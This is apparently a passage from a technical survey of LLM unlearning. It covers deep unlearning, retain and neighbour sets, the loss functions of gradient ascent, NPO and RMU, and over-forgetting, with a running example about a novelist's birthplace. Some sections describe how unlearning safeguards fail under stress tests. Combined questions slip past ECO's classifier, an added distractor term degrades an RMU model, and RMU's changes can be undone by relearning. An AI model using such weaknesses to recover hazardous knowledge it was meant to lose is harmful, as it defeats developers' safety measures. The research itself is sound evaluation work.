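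Synthetic text can cover many more phrasings than the original documents did, but a generator that never read an obscure blog cannot write questions about what the blog said. Synthetic text also has no reference model in the sense of data unlearning. The training data never contained the synthetic texts, so retraining without them would give another copy of the original model. A synthetic forget set therefore requires some other definition of what the unlearned model should resemble.

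### Closure and deep unlearning

Suppose the developer's forget set covers every phrasing of the statement that Varn was born in Riga, and the model loses all of them. Call the birthplace $k$. The model still retains both parts of the clue in document 4, which are the fact that Varn won the prize, $a$, and the prize's rule about birthplaces, $b$.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this problem into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model holds and $R$ a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. One such rule is that if a person won a prize, and the prize is open only to writers born in some city, then the person was born there. The closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains the facts in $K$ and everything that follows from them by these rules. If $U$ is the set of facts that a method removes, the method has deeply unlearned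 $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Removing only $k$ fails, because $a$ and $b$ still imply it. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. Removing $k$ and either $a$ or $b$ succeeds. Removing all three also succeeds but removes more than necessary. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough, so Varn's birthplace has two minimal sets, $\{k, a\}$ and $\{k, b\}$.

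They score a method with two numbers. Recall is the largest share of any minimal set $U^*$ that the method removed:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still holds after unlearning. Suppose the model holds 100 facts, including $k$, $a$ and $b$. A method that removes only $k$ has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes $k$, $a$ and 20 unrelated facts has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 78/98, or about 0.80.

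Real knowledge bases were too incomplete for such a test, so Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations of families. Their dataset has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They fine-tuned four models on it and chose 55 family facts to unlearn, one at a time, with each of four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. The last two start by overtraining a copy of the model on the target fact. The task vector method then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model, while Who's Harry Potter lowers the probabilities of the tokens that overtraining made more likely.

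The table gives the average accuracy at settings where recall was at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Even the best result, 0.77, means losing almost a quarter of the other facts to remove one. The damage was mostly to the family relationships, which resemble the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for the biographical facts and was about 0.6 for the family facts. Removing just the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy.

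The recall threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. A method that blocks every deduction must have removed every fact in at least one minimal set, so its recall is 1. At any lower recall, someone could still deduce the target from what the model retains.

However, these methods used only the target fact. If they also removed supporting facts, it was because changes to one fact happened to spread to others. The results show that this spread does not follow the logical links between facts, but they do not show that a forget set containing the supporting facts would fail.

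Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried such a forget set in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They look for chains of facts that lead to the target and check that each chain supports it. Then, from the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, they choose the one in which the model has the least total confidence. If the model is 60% confident that Varn won the prize and 90% confident of the prize's rule, the method removes the fact that Varn won. In experiments on Harry Potter facts, this worked better than removing the target alone and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. However, the method can only break the chains it finds, and the search takes about 80 seconds for each target.

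For someone like Varn, three difficulties remain. The first is that Wu and colleagues' definition covers only the facts in the model, not what its users already know. Removing $k$ and $b$ satisfies the definition, but a user who knows the rule of the prize can still deduce the forgotten fact by asking the model what Varn has won.

Many clues are also weaker than a logical rule. If the prize went to Riga writers nine times out of ten, a user could not deduce that a particular winner was a Riga writer, but could still guess correctly most of the time.

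The definition also covers only facts that support the target, not those that follow from it. In model editing, by contrast, a changed fact should carry through to its consequences. "Varn was born in Latvia" follows from her birth in Riga but does not imply it, so deep unlearning lets the model keep it. *From Domains to Instances* counts logical consequences as part of the target, so its ideal forget set would include the Latvia fact. A developer who wants closure has to specify whether the forget set should include facts that support the target, facts that follow from it, or both.

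How closely a fact is connected to others also affects whether it leaks. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models recalled well-connected facts about Harry Potter and about US senators more often before unlearning, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, they recalled well-connected facts less often than less connected ones.

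### The complement, a sample or a stand-in

The model should keep everything outside the target, but nobody can train or test on all of it. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, note that the complement of the forget set could be all of the pretraining data. For the retain set, developers use a sample of that data if they have access to it, or a stand-in such as Wikipedia articles or trivia questions.

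The full complement would also be wrong for knowledge unlearning. In Varn's case it contains document 4, which holds a clue to her birthplace. A developer who trains the model to preserve that document strengthens the clue while trying to remove the birthplace. Because a retain set can contain restatements of the target or clues to it, the developer has to search it as carefully as the forget set.

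General ability is the easiest thing to protect. *RA$^2$* (2026) tested retain sets of between 25 and 500 different Wikipedia passages, repeating the smaller sets to keep the amount of training the same. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the model scored 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. Its scores on material close to the hazardous target changed much more, with one rising from 41.8% to 51.8% and another falling from 56.3% to 48.4%.

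A steady score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept nearby knowledge. Peleg and colleagues unlearned their four topics one after another from the Llama model, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%, but its score on the questions closest to the targets, such as those about the Challenger's earlier flights, fell from 44.0% to 17.3%.

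### Which neighbours need protection

Because the damage is uneven, researchers build neighbour sets, which are parts of the retain set that they expect unlearning to harm. Bushipaka and colleagues use an example much like Varn's, the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. If a model has to forget that Varchi was born in Florence, the direct neighbours include facts about Florence, and the indirect neighbours include other Italian historians of the period. A third kind is questions of the same form, such as when an unrelated person was born.

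Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested which of these unlearning damages most. They unlearned ten well-known people from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and some of TOFU's invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter one. They used gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that train the model to output responses such as "I don't know", and adjusted each to reach a similar level of forgetting.

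For the real people, they compared three neighbour sets. If J. K. Rowling is a target, the domain set has questions about other writers such as Mark Twain, and the entity set has questions about people linked to her, such as Emma Watson. The syntactic set has questions like "When was Nelson Mandela born?", which match a question in the forget set apart from the name. To find these, they replaced names and dates with placeholders and measured similarity as

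$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of edits that turns one question into the other and $|s|$ is a question's length. Two questions that differ only in the name score 1. Changing "When" to "Where" takes two edits and still leaves a score of about 0.9.

The syntactic set lost the most in both experiments, while the domain and entity sets lost about the same amount. Questions that matched the forget set in both form and subject did worst. Chang and Lee also found that questions of the same form about companies, products and creative works generally suffered more than those about people, which is hard to explain if the loss depends mainly on closeness of subject.

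They then used each neighbour set in turn as the retain set. Training on syntactic neighbours protected the syntactic set best, beating the other choices by an average of 14.7 percentage points with one kind of retain loss and 7.35 points with another. It also protected the domain and entity sets about as well as, or better than, training on those sets directly. This is evidence for choosing questions of the same form if a developer can use only one kind of neighbour.

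It is less clear why this happens. "When was X born?" is worded like the questions in the forget set, but it also asks for the same kind of fact. Performance on the syntactic neighbours still fell more after Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, so wording alone cannot be the cause. The model may have become less likely to give anyone's date of birth, however the question is worded.

Their comparison also leaves out a group that matters to Varn, the other facts about a person when only one fact is the target. These facts have to stay, though they should go if the target is the whole person, and they may be the most at risk of being removed by accident. Peleg and colleagues tested this with the Challenger disaster, using a retain set that covered related topics but had no questions about the shuttle itself. Four of the six methods reduced the model's score on the shuttle's other history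 from 44% to zero.

In that experiment, whether scores fell more on questions of the same form or on nearby topics depended on the unlearning method. With gradient ascent plus retain training, the score fell from 36% to 6% on questions of the same form and from 36% to 13.6% on nearby topics. With NPO, the score was lower on nearby topics, at 20.8% compared with 26% on questions of the same form, even though the retain set had included nearby topics and no questions of the same form. The word "Challenger" alone could also cause errors. Several models failed to say which letter in it is the first to appear twice, and RMU affected every capitalised "Challenger" but not "challenger".

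It seems safer to mix several kinds of neighbour, as Bushipaka and colleagues recommend after finding that a single kind gave poorer results. For Varn, the retain set would need the titles of her novels, facts about Riga, the birthplaces of other writers and unrelated text that uses her surname.

Collecting such a set is often difficult. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) points out that the knowledge most at risk tends to be rare or private, so a company may have little data about it. Substitutes don't work quite as well. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced matched neighbours with general Wikipedia text, scores on the neighbours fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. These losses are small, but the change did not clearly improve forgetting.

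Even carefully chosen neighbours reflect a human idea of what is related. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing one entity can damage the model's knowledge of others that have no obvious connection to it, and so would not appear on a list of similar people or questions. This happens because the model represents these entities in overlapping ways.

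### When one question touches both sets

Most benchmarks keep forget questions and retain questions clearly separate. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers on language model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with this kind of split. They then made harmless changes that brought the two kinds of question together.

In one test on TOFU, each prompt joined a question about an author the model should have forgotten to a question about one it should remember. A model retrained without the forgotten author behaved correctly, making up an answer to the first question and answering the second from what it had learned. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and corrupts their input, didn't flag the pair, so the model gave both answers, including the one ECO was supposed to block. Both methods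 had looked good when the questions were asked separately. Gradient ascent did worse on separate questions, but pairing them affected it much less.

In WMDP, one wrong answer in each ordinary multiple-choice question was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in the forget texts. The correct answer remained, and the original model generally did better after the change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The model trained with RMU lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on college biology and 28% across all subjects.

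When the forget set and the retain set are fully separate, a method can succeed by detecting which set a question belongs to, without removing any knowledge from the model. Thaker and colleagues showed this by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten TOFU author's full name appears in the question or the answer. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and let through every correct answer in the retain set.

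*BLUR* (2025) builds a benchmark from such combined questions and finds that methods that do well on separate sets fail on it. Someone asking about Varn might naturally combine two questions, such as which of her novels won the prize and where she comes from. The developer needs to include questions like this in the test, with a stated correct answer for each part.

Combining questions does not help if the two sets contradict each other. RWKU requires a model to forget a famous person but keep its knowledge of closely connected people and things. Thaker and colleagues point out that this assumes the two sets are disjoint. If a neighbour question depends on the forgotten knowledge, successful unlearning should make the model worse at answering it, so a method that unlearns correctly will score lower. The methods tested in RWKU could not do well on both sets at once. Flaws in the methods may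 explain some of this, but we cannot tell how much from the scores alone.

### Dual-use knowledge and the choice of a boundary

The contradiction is hardest to avoid with dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. WMDP asks a model to lose hazardous biology and computer security, and to keep the ordinary virology and computer security that a student would learn. Thaker and colleagues give the published results for RMU:

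| Questions | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The overall score hardly changes, while virology accuracy drops to about chance on four-option questions. This counts as damage on the benchmark because virology is in the retain set. But closure suggests that some of the loss may be unavoidable. If a hazardous fact follows from several textbook facts, a model that keeps the textbook facts also keeps the means of deducing it.

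Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the benchmark's questions to tell the hazardous ones from the rest. On the other half, blocking the questions it flagged lowered the hazardous biology score to 31.7% and left the virology score at 49.4%. The classifier separates the questions without changing the knowledge behind them, so this result doesn't show that the knowledge can be divided as cleanly. The questions could quite possibly be sorted perfectly even if their answers depend on the same facts.

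A developer can't find the boundary by technical means alone, because someone has to decide what is worth keeping. Even a retrained reference model, which looks like the most objective option, depends on that decision. It could be used to measure exactly how much virology a model should lose, including any derived capability, but only after someone has chosen which documents to leave out of its training data. Leaving out only papers on laboratory methods would give a different answer from leaving out every virology textbook.

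Deep unlearning has the same gap. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset, and their definition treats all of these sets as equally good. Removing either the prize or its rule would hide Varn's birthplace, but the rule matters to every other winner, and Varn is probably proud of the prize. Wang and colleagues' method chooses by keeping whatever the model assigns the highest confidence, which is also a policy and favours famous facts over obscure ones, whether or not they are more valuable.

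For hazardous subjects, experts could in principle measure how much a given fact would help an attacker and how many legitimate questions the model would get wrong without it. But these measurements alone don't determine how many such errors to accept for a given reduction in risk.

Peleg and colleagues call unlearning ill-defined without a fine-grained boundary between what to forget and what to keep. Their evidence is that drawing this boundary more finely in the training data improved forgetting for every method except RMU. They drew their own boundary with the help of a language model and then checked it by hand. For example, they decided that a model should forget details of Steve Jobs's medical history but keep information about the rest of his life. Few people would object to that, or to removing a private home address, since little else that people want to know depends on the address.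 These are still policy choices, but they are easy enough not to need debate.

People disagree about whether a model should retain virology, and a developer doesn't avoid that question by using general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Such a set protects the model's overall score but leaves the effect on virology up to the unlearning method. RMU left the model guessing on virology questions.

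## The optimisation problem and what its solution looks like

Once a developer has a forget set and a retain set, most unlearning methods combine them into one quantity and train the model to make it as small as possible. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $L_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and $L_r$ is the retain loss, which is low when the model does well on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much the retain loss counts. Some papers put $\lambda$ in front of the forget loss instead, as Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, do. A large $\lambda$ then means more forgetting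 rather than more protection.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, but the methods it lists minimise a weighted sum like the one above, which doesn't include one. Whether minimising the sum leads to the retrained model depends on the losses.

Two retain losses are common: the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives another writer's true birthplace a probability of 0.7. Ordinary training pushes this towards 1, while the KL divergence is lowest if it stays at 0.7. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, object to the ordinary training loss because the original model already does well on the retain set, so pushing the loss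 lower can overfit the model to those examples and make forgetting harder. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, notes that the KL version often does better in experiments.

### Gradient ascent has no lowest point

In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

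Here $F$ is the forget set, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer to forget, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the set. If the model gives "Riga" a probability of 0.94, this loss is about −0.06. At a probability of 0.01 it is −4.6, at $10^{-10}$ it is −23, and at $10^{-20}$ it is −46. The loss has no minimum, so training never stops by itself. Lowering the probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ reduces the loss by as much as lowering it from 1 to $10^{-10}$, although no user could notice the first change.

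Gradient ascent also pushes too weakly at the start and too strongly later. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes the logit of "Riga" down with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This strength is only 0.06 when the model is sure of the answer, and it approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0. Klochkov reports that the model has difficulty leaving its starting point without an optimiser such as AdamW, and that the gradients later explode and can make the model collapse.

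Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU's invented authors, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. Adding a retain loss did not prevent this. Qin and colleagues show one such model answering a question about an author's award with "Sorry" followed by "Christmas" over and over.

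A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever "Riga" loses goes to other tokens. Gradient ascent does not specify which tokens. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) blames this lack of guidance for nonsensical answers and makes the same criticism of NPO.

### Negative preference optimisation slows the push

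NPO adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer in the forget set as rejected and leave out the preferred one. Let $r$ be the answer's new probability divided by its probability in the original model. (Papers on NPO often call the original model the "reference model", which is a different use of the term from the one here.) The loss is

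$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number chosen in advance. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by the weight

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

Before training, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 at $r = 10^{-10}$ and 0.02 at $r = 10^{-20}$, so answers that have become very improbable have little effect on the model. A smaller $\beta$ delays this, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

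For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Each tenfold increase in steps under NPO eventually adds about the same distance as the last.

Slowing the process does not ensure that it stops in the right place. If the probability of "Riga" falls from 0.94 to 0.094, $r$ is 0.1 and the weight is still 0.89. The weight falls faster for long answers because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes a tenth as probable, $r$ is $10^{-20}$. The variant SimNPO divides the answer's log-probability by its length and does not use the original model.

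Klochkov proposes the loss $-\log(1-p)$, which pushes hardest at the start. The table compares how hard three losses push down the logit of "Riga", a single token whose probability starts at 0.94.

| Probability of "Riga" | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Klochkov's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

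All three losses keep lowering the probability of the forget set, and they differ only in how strongly they do so along the way. A retain loss can stop the decline at some intermediate probability, which depends on $\lambda$ and on how much the forget and retain sets have in common.

### RMU scrambles the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model rather than on its output. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. In the form given by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the RMU loss is

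$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\lVert h_\theta(x) - cu \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the retain set, $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model. The double bars measure the length of a vector. The direction $u$ is random but fixed before training, $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go, and $\alpha$ (alpha) plays the part of $\lambda$. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), $u$ has length 1 and its entries come from random draws between 0 and 1.

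Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values 4 and 1 on a sentence about Varn. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, the destination is (6, 8) and the forget loss is $2^2 + 7^2 = 53$. Training moves the activations towards (6, 8), where the loss is zero. The second term holds the activations on the retain set at their original values.

Dang and colleagues explain that if every token of a forget text produces nearly the same activations, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text was about. The model then becomes less confident in its next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that training fails to converge when the activations on forget texts are longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant sets $c$ in proportion to the length of the original activations.

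RMU therefore has a definite target, unlike gradient ascent. But a model that had never read about Varn would still process a sentence about her as ordinary English, and there is no reason to expect its activations to point in RMU's random direction. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, CUT, with a more meaningful direction. This direction is the difference between the original model's activations on "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and those on "You are an expert at" the same subject. CUT adds a multiple of this difference to the original activations on the forget texts, so its target still contains whatever else those activations encoded.

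RMU's changes may also be easy to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to the loss gradient, $h_\theta(x) - cu$, which lies largely along the main directions of variation in the activations. The paper's variant of RMU restricts the gradient to the minor directions.

### Giving the model something else to say

Several other losses specify where the lost probability should go. Mekala and colleagues have a language model write plausible alternative answers, then train the model to prefer these to the answer in the forget set. They use several alternatives per question because a model trained on just one may confidently repeat it, which would be misinformation. Training on "I don't know" is simpler, but that answer is far from what the model would normally say, so Mekala and colleagues argue that it requires more drastic changes to the parameters.

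The model can also learn to copy another model's probabilities. Klochkov discusses an "incompetent teacher", a smaller model that may not have memorised the forget set. Zare Zade and colleagues make a teacher from the original model by flattening its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In their tests, moderate flattening made factual words much less probable but had a weaker effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the".

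These losses are minimised when the model matches its teacher. Minimising them approximates data unlearning, as defined, only to the extent that the teacher resembles a retrained model. A retrained model would be the ideal teacher, but a developer who had one could use it directly instead of training another model to match it.

### Choosing lambda

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the losses it weighs. For RMU these are squared distances, and for NPO they are log probabilities of answers, which grow in magnitude with the answer's length. Entesari and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ for every method they compared with their own, which doesn't treat those methods equally and may explain some of their own method's advantage.

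Raising $\lambda$ does not always reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 while using NPO to remove 10% of TOFU's authors. General ability rose throughout. The model's behaviour on the forget set became more like a retrained model's until $\lambda$ reached 2, then less like it. They guess that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The best $\lambda$ also depends on the size of the request. They used 5 to remove half of the authors and 12 to remove 90%.

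The two losses can also conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the forget loss falls fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ while the retain loss falls fastest in the direction $(-1, 1)$. The combined step is $(1 - \lambda, \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.75$ this step lowers both losses, but at $\lambda = 2$ it raises the forget loss, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ it raises the retain loss. The two directions change during training, so a value of $\lambda$ that works at one step may fail at the next.

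*BLUR*, a 2025 paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues whose method shares its name with the benchmark of combined questions, reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With NPO and a fixed $\lambda$, the updates kept switching between favouring the forget loss and the retain loss, and the two gradients mostly pointed in conflicting directions.

### A budget or an order of priority

Entesari and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constraint:

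$$\min_\theta \; L_f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_r(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the highest retain loss that the developer will accept. If the original model's retain loss is 2.0 and the developer allows a rise of 5%, the budget is 2.1. The training program still uses a $\lambda$, but adjusts it during training. When the retain loss exceeds the budget, the program raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess. When the loss is below the budget, the program lowers $\lambda$, which can fall to zero, at which point the updates serve only to forget.

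A budget for the retain loss lets the developer state how much damage is tolerable instead of guessing a weight, and it avoids wasting effort on improving a retain loss that is already good enough. However, the theory behind it assumes convex losses, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee may not strictly hold for a real network. The budget also applies only to the average loss. With 100 retain examples, the loss on one could rise by 10 while the others stayed the same, and the average would rise by only 0.1, to 2.1. The model could therefore completely lose the title of one of Varn's novels without exceeding the budget.

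Reisizadeh and colleagues put forgetting first. Their formulation has two levels:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_r(\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta = \arg\min_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

The set $\Theta$ contains every choice of parameters that minimises the forget loss. From these, the developer picks the one with the lowest retain loss. In the paper's toy example, the model has one parameter, the forget loss is $|\theta - 1| + |\theta + 1|$ and the retain loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$. Every value from −1 to 1 minimises the forget loss, and the solution is 1 because it is the closest of these to 2. Minimising a weighted sum, with weight $\lambda = 2$ on the retain loss, would instead give 1.5, where the forget loss is above its minimum.

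The weighted sum also gives exactly 1 for any positive $\lambda$ up to 1, so the example is less decisive than it looks. The two-level form removes the risk of choosing too high a $\lambda$, but it needs a forget loss with a minimum. Gradient ascent's loss has no minimum, and NPO's only approaches its lower bound as the answer's probability approaches zero. In practice, the paper's algorithm takes a step that lowers the forget loss and adds only the part of the retain step that is orthogonal to that step.

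When forgetting damages the model's other abilities, Entesari and colleagues stop once the damage reaches the budget, while Reisizadeh and colleagues accept whatever damage complete forgetting requires. Reisizadeh and colleagues reason that failing to remove sensitive information can be unacceptable, for instance under privacy law. That priority is reasonable for a home address, but a developer removing virology knowledge might well choose the opposite one, so neither formulation settles how far forgetting should go.

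### Why the lowest loss can be the wrong answer

Take one of the retrained models in the Varn example that still names Riga because of document 4. Suppose it gives Riga a probability of 0.40 and each of three other cities 0.20, while the original model gave Riga 0.94 and each of the others 0.02. The total variation distance measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

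$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

where $v$ runs over the possible answers. For the original and retrained models, this is half of $0.54 + 3 \times 0.18$, or 0.54. The table adds two models that unlearning might produce.

| Model | Riga | Three other cities | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Riga driven to zero | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40 |
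| Riga at 0.40, the rest on Tallinn | 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 |

Reducing Riga's probability to zero removes only about a quarter of the original distance from the retrained model. If the other cities shared the lost probability equally at every step, the model would have matched the retrained one exactly when Riga was at 0.40. Reducing Riga further would then have made the match worse, which is called over-forgetting. Gradient ascent and NPO both have a lower forget loss at zero than at 0.40.

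The model that favours Tallinn has exactly the right forget loss, since its probability for Riga is correct, but it is just as far from the retrained model. If the other 0.60 had gone to meaningless tokens, the distance would be 0.60, more than before unlearning. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, found a similar effect in small networks that had to forget one class of handwritten digits. They matched the forget loss of several methods to that of a retrained network, but the resulting networks still behaved very differently from one another and from the retrained network.

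For knowledge unlearning, 0.40 is arguably the wrong target, because the retrained model still has the clue from document 4. A better reference might give each of the four cities 0.25. Reducing Riga's probability to zero would still leave a distance of 0.25 from that reference, and it would look suspicious, because anyone who could see the probabilities would notice that one city had been ruled out. Mekala and colleagues make a similar point about nonsensical answers, which may reveal that a developer has unlearned something and make it easier to work out what was in the training data.

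Entesari and colleagues also warn against over-forgetting, pointing out that even a retrained model doesn't reach an extremely low loss on the forget set. Yet their forget loss is lowest when every token in the vocabulary is equally probable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the four cities would have a combined probability of 0.00004, and the distance from the retrained model would be almost 1. In their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method also overshot the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.693, getting 0.960, which they count as the best result.

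The mismatch comes from the objective itself as well as from how long training runs. Zhao and colleagues write gradient ascent with a retain loss as ordinary training in which the forget set has a negative weight, $-\rho$. The original training gave those records a weight of 1 and retraining gives them 0, so training with any positive $\rho$ targets a different model from the retrained one. A higher $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller $\rho$.

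For linear regression they calculate the resulting error exactly. With a single forgotten record, their formula for the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on that record reduces to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,e, \qquad a = \frac{\rho k}{n}$$

where $e$ is the retrained model's own error on the record, $n$ is the number of training records and $k$ is the record's leverage, which is high if the record is unlike the retained data. Suppose the retrained model predicts a value that is 2 too high. At $a = 0.1$ the unlearned model's prediction is a further 0.22 too high. At $a = 0.5$ the gap is 2, and at $a = 0.9$ it is 18. At $a = 1$ the objective no longer has a single lowest point. The same objective can therefore be nearly harmless for a typical record and disastrous for a distinctive one. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks only as an approximation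 near the retrained model.

A second argument concerns forget sets chosen at random. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) point out that a retrained model should be about as accurate on such a set as on new data, since it has seen neither. For 1,000 random records, their bound puts the chance that the two accuracies differ by 5 percentage points or more below 1.4%. If the retrained model gets 90% of new examples right, an unlearned model that gets none of the forget set right is therefore far from matching it. This bound does not apply to a request like Varn's, which is not random. The paper also proves that when the forget and retain sets are correlated, the objective's solution can be further from the retrained model than the original model was.

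### When to stop and how much computation to allow

If training passes the right answer on its way to the lowest loss, a developer could try to stop it there. In the Varn example, that means stopping when Riga reaches 0.40. But the developer can only get this number from the retrained model. Jang and colleagues instead stop when the model predicts a passage no better than unseen text, which requires no retraining.

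A single stopping time may also not suit the whole forget set, because different examples reach their targets at different rates. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied between tasks without a clear pattern. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried gradient ascent on ten random images and found a few runs that seemed to succeed. They warn that selecting those runs by comparing them with retrained models is misleading, because a developer without retrained models could not make that selection. They also prove that for some correlated forget sets, stopping early does not help, because the first step already leads away from the retrained model.

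Some definitions also limit computation. Mekala and colleagues require that unlearning take $O(|F|)$ steps, where $|F|$ is the number of examples in the forget set. The number of steps can grow at most in proportion to the size of the forget set, however large the training set is, which rules out retraining from scratch.

The notation leaves the constant open, so for Varn's three posts the limit could be 30 steps or 30,000. It also doesn't count the runs a developer makes while looking for a good $\lambda$ or stopping time. Twenty trial runs take 20 times as much computation as one, even if each stays within the limit. In one of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' experiments on images, some runs that combined ascent with training on the retain set did bring the model closer to a retrained one without breaking the model. Each took about a quarter as much computation as retraining, to remove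 0.2% of the data.

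## How success is tested, and what each test certifies

Researchers run separate tests on the finished model because a low loss does not show that unlearning has worked. In practice, any model that passes the test counts as unlearned, so the test becomes the definition. Tests differ mainly in what they compare the model with: a retrained model, an absolute score or the accuracy of random guessing. Finding the least thorough method that would pass a test is a good way to see what the test certifies.

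### Recall no better than for unseen text

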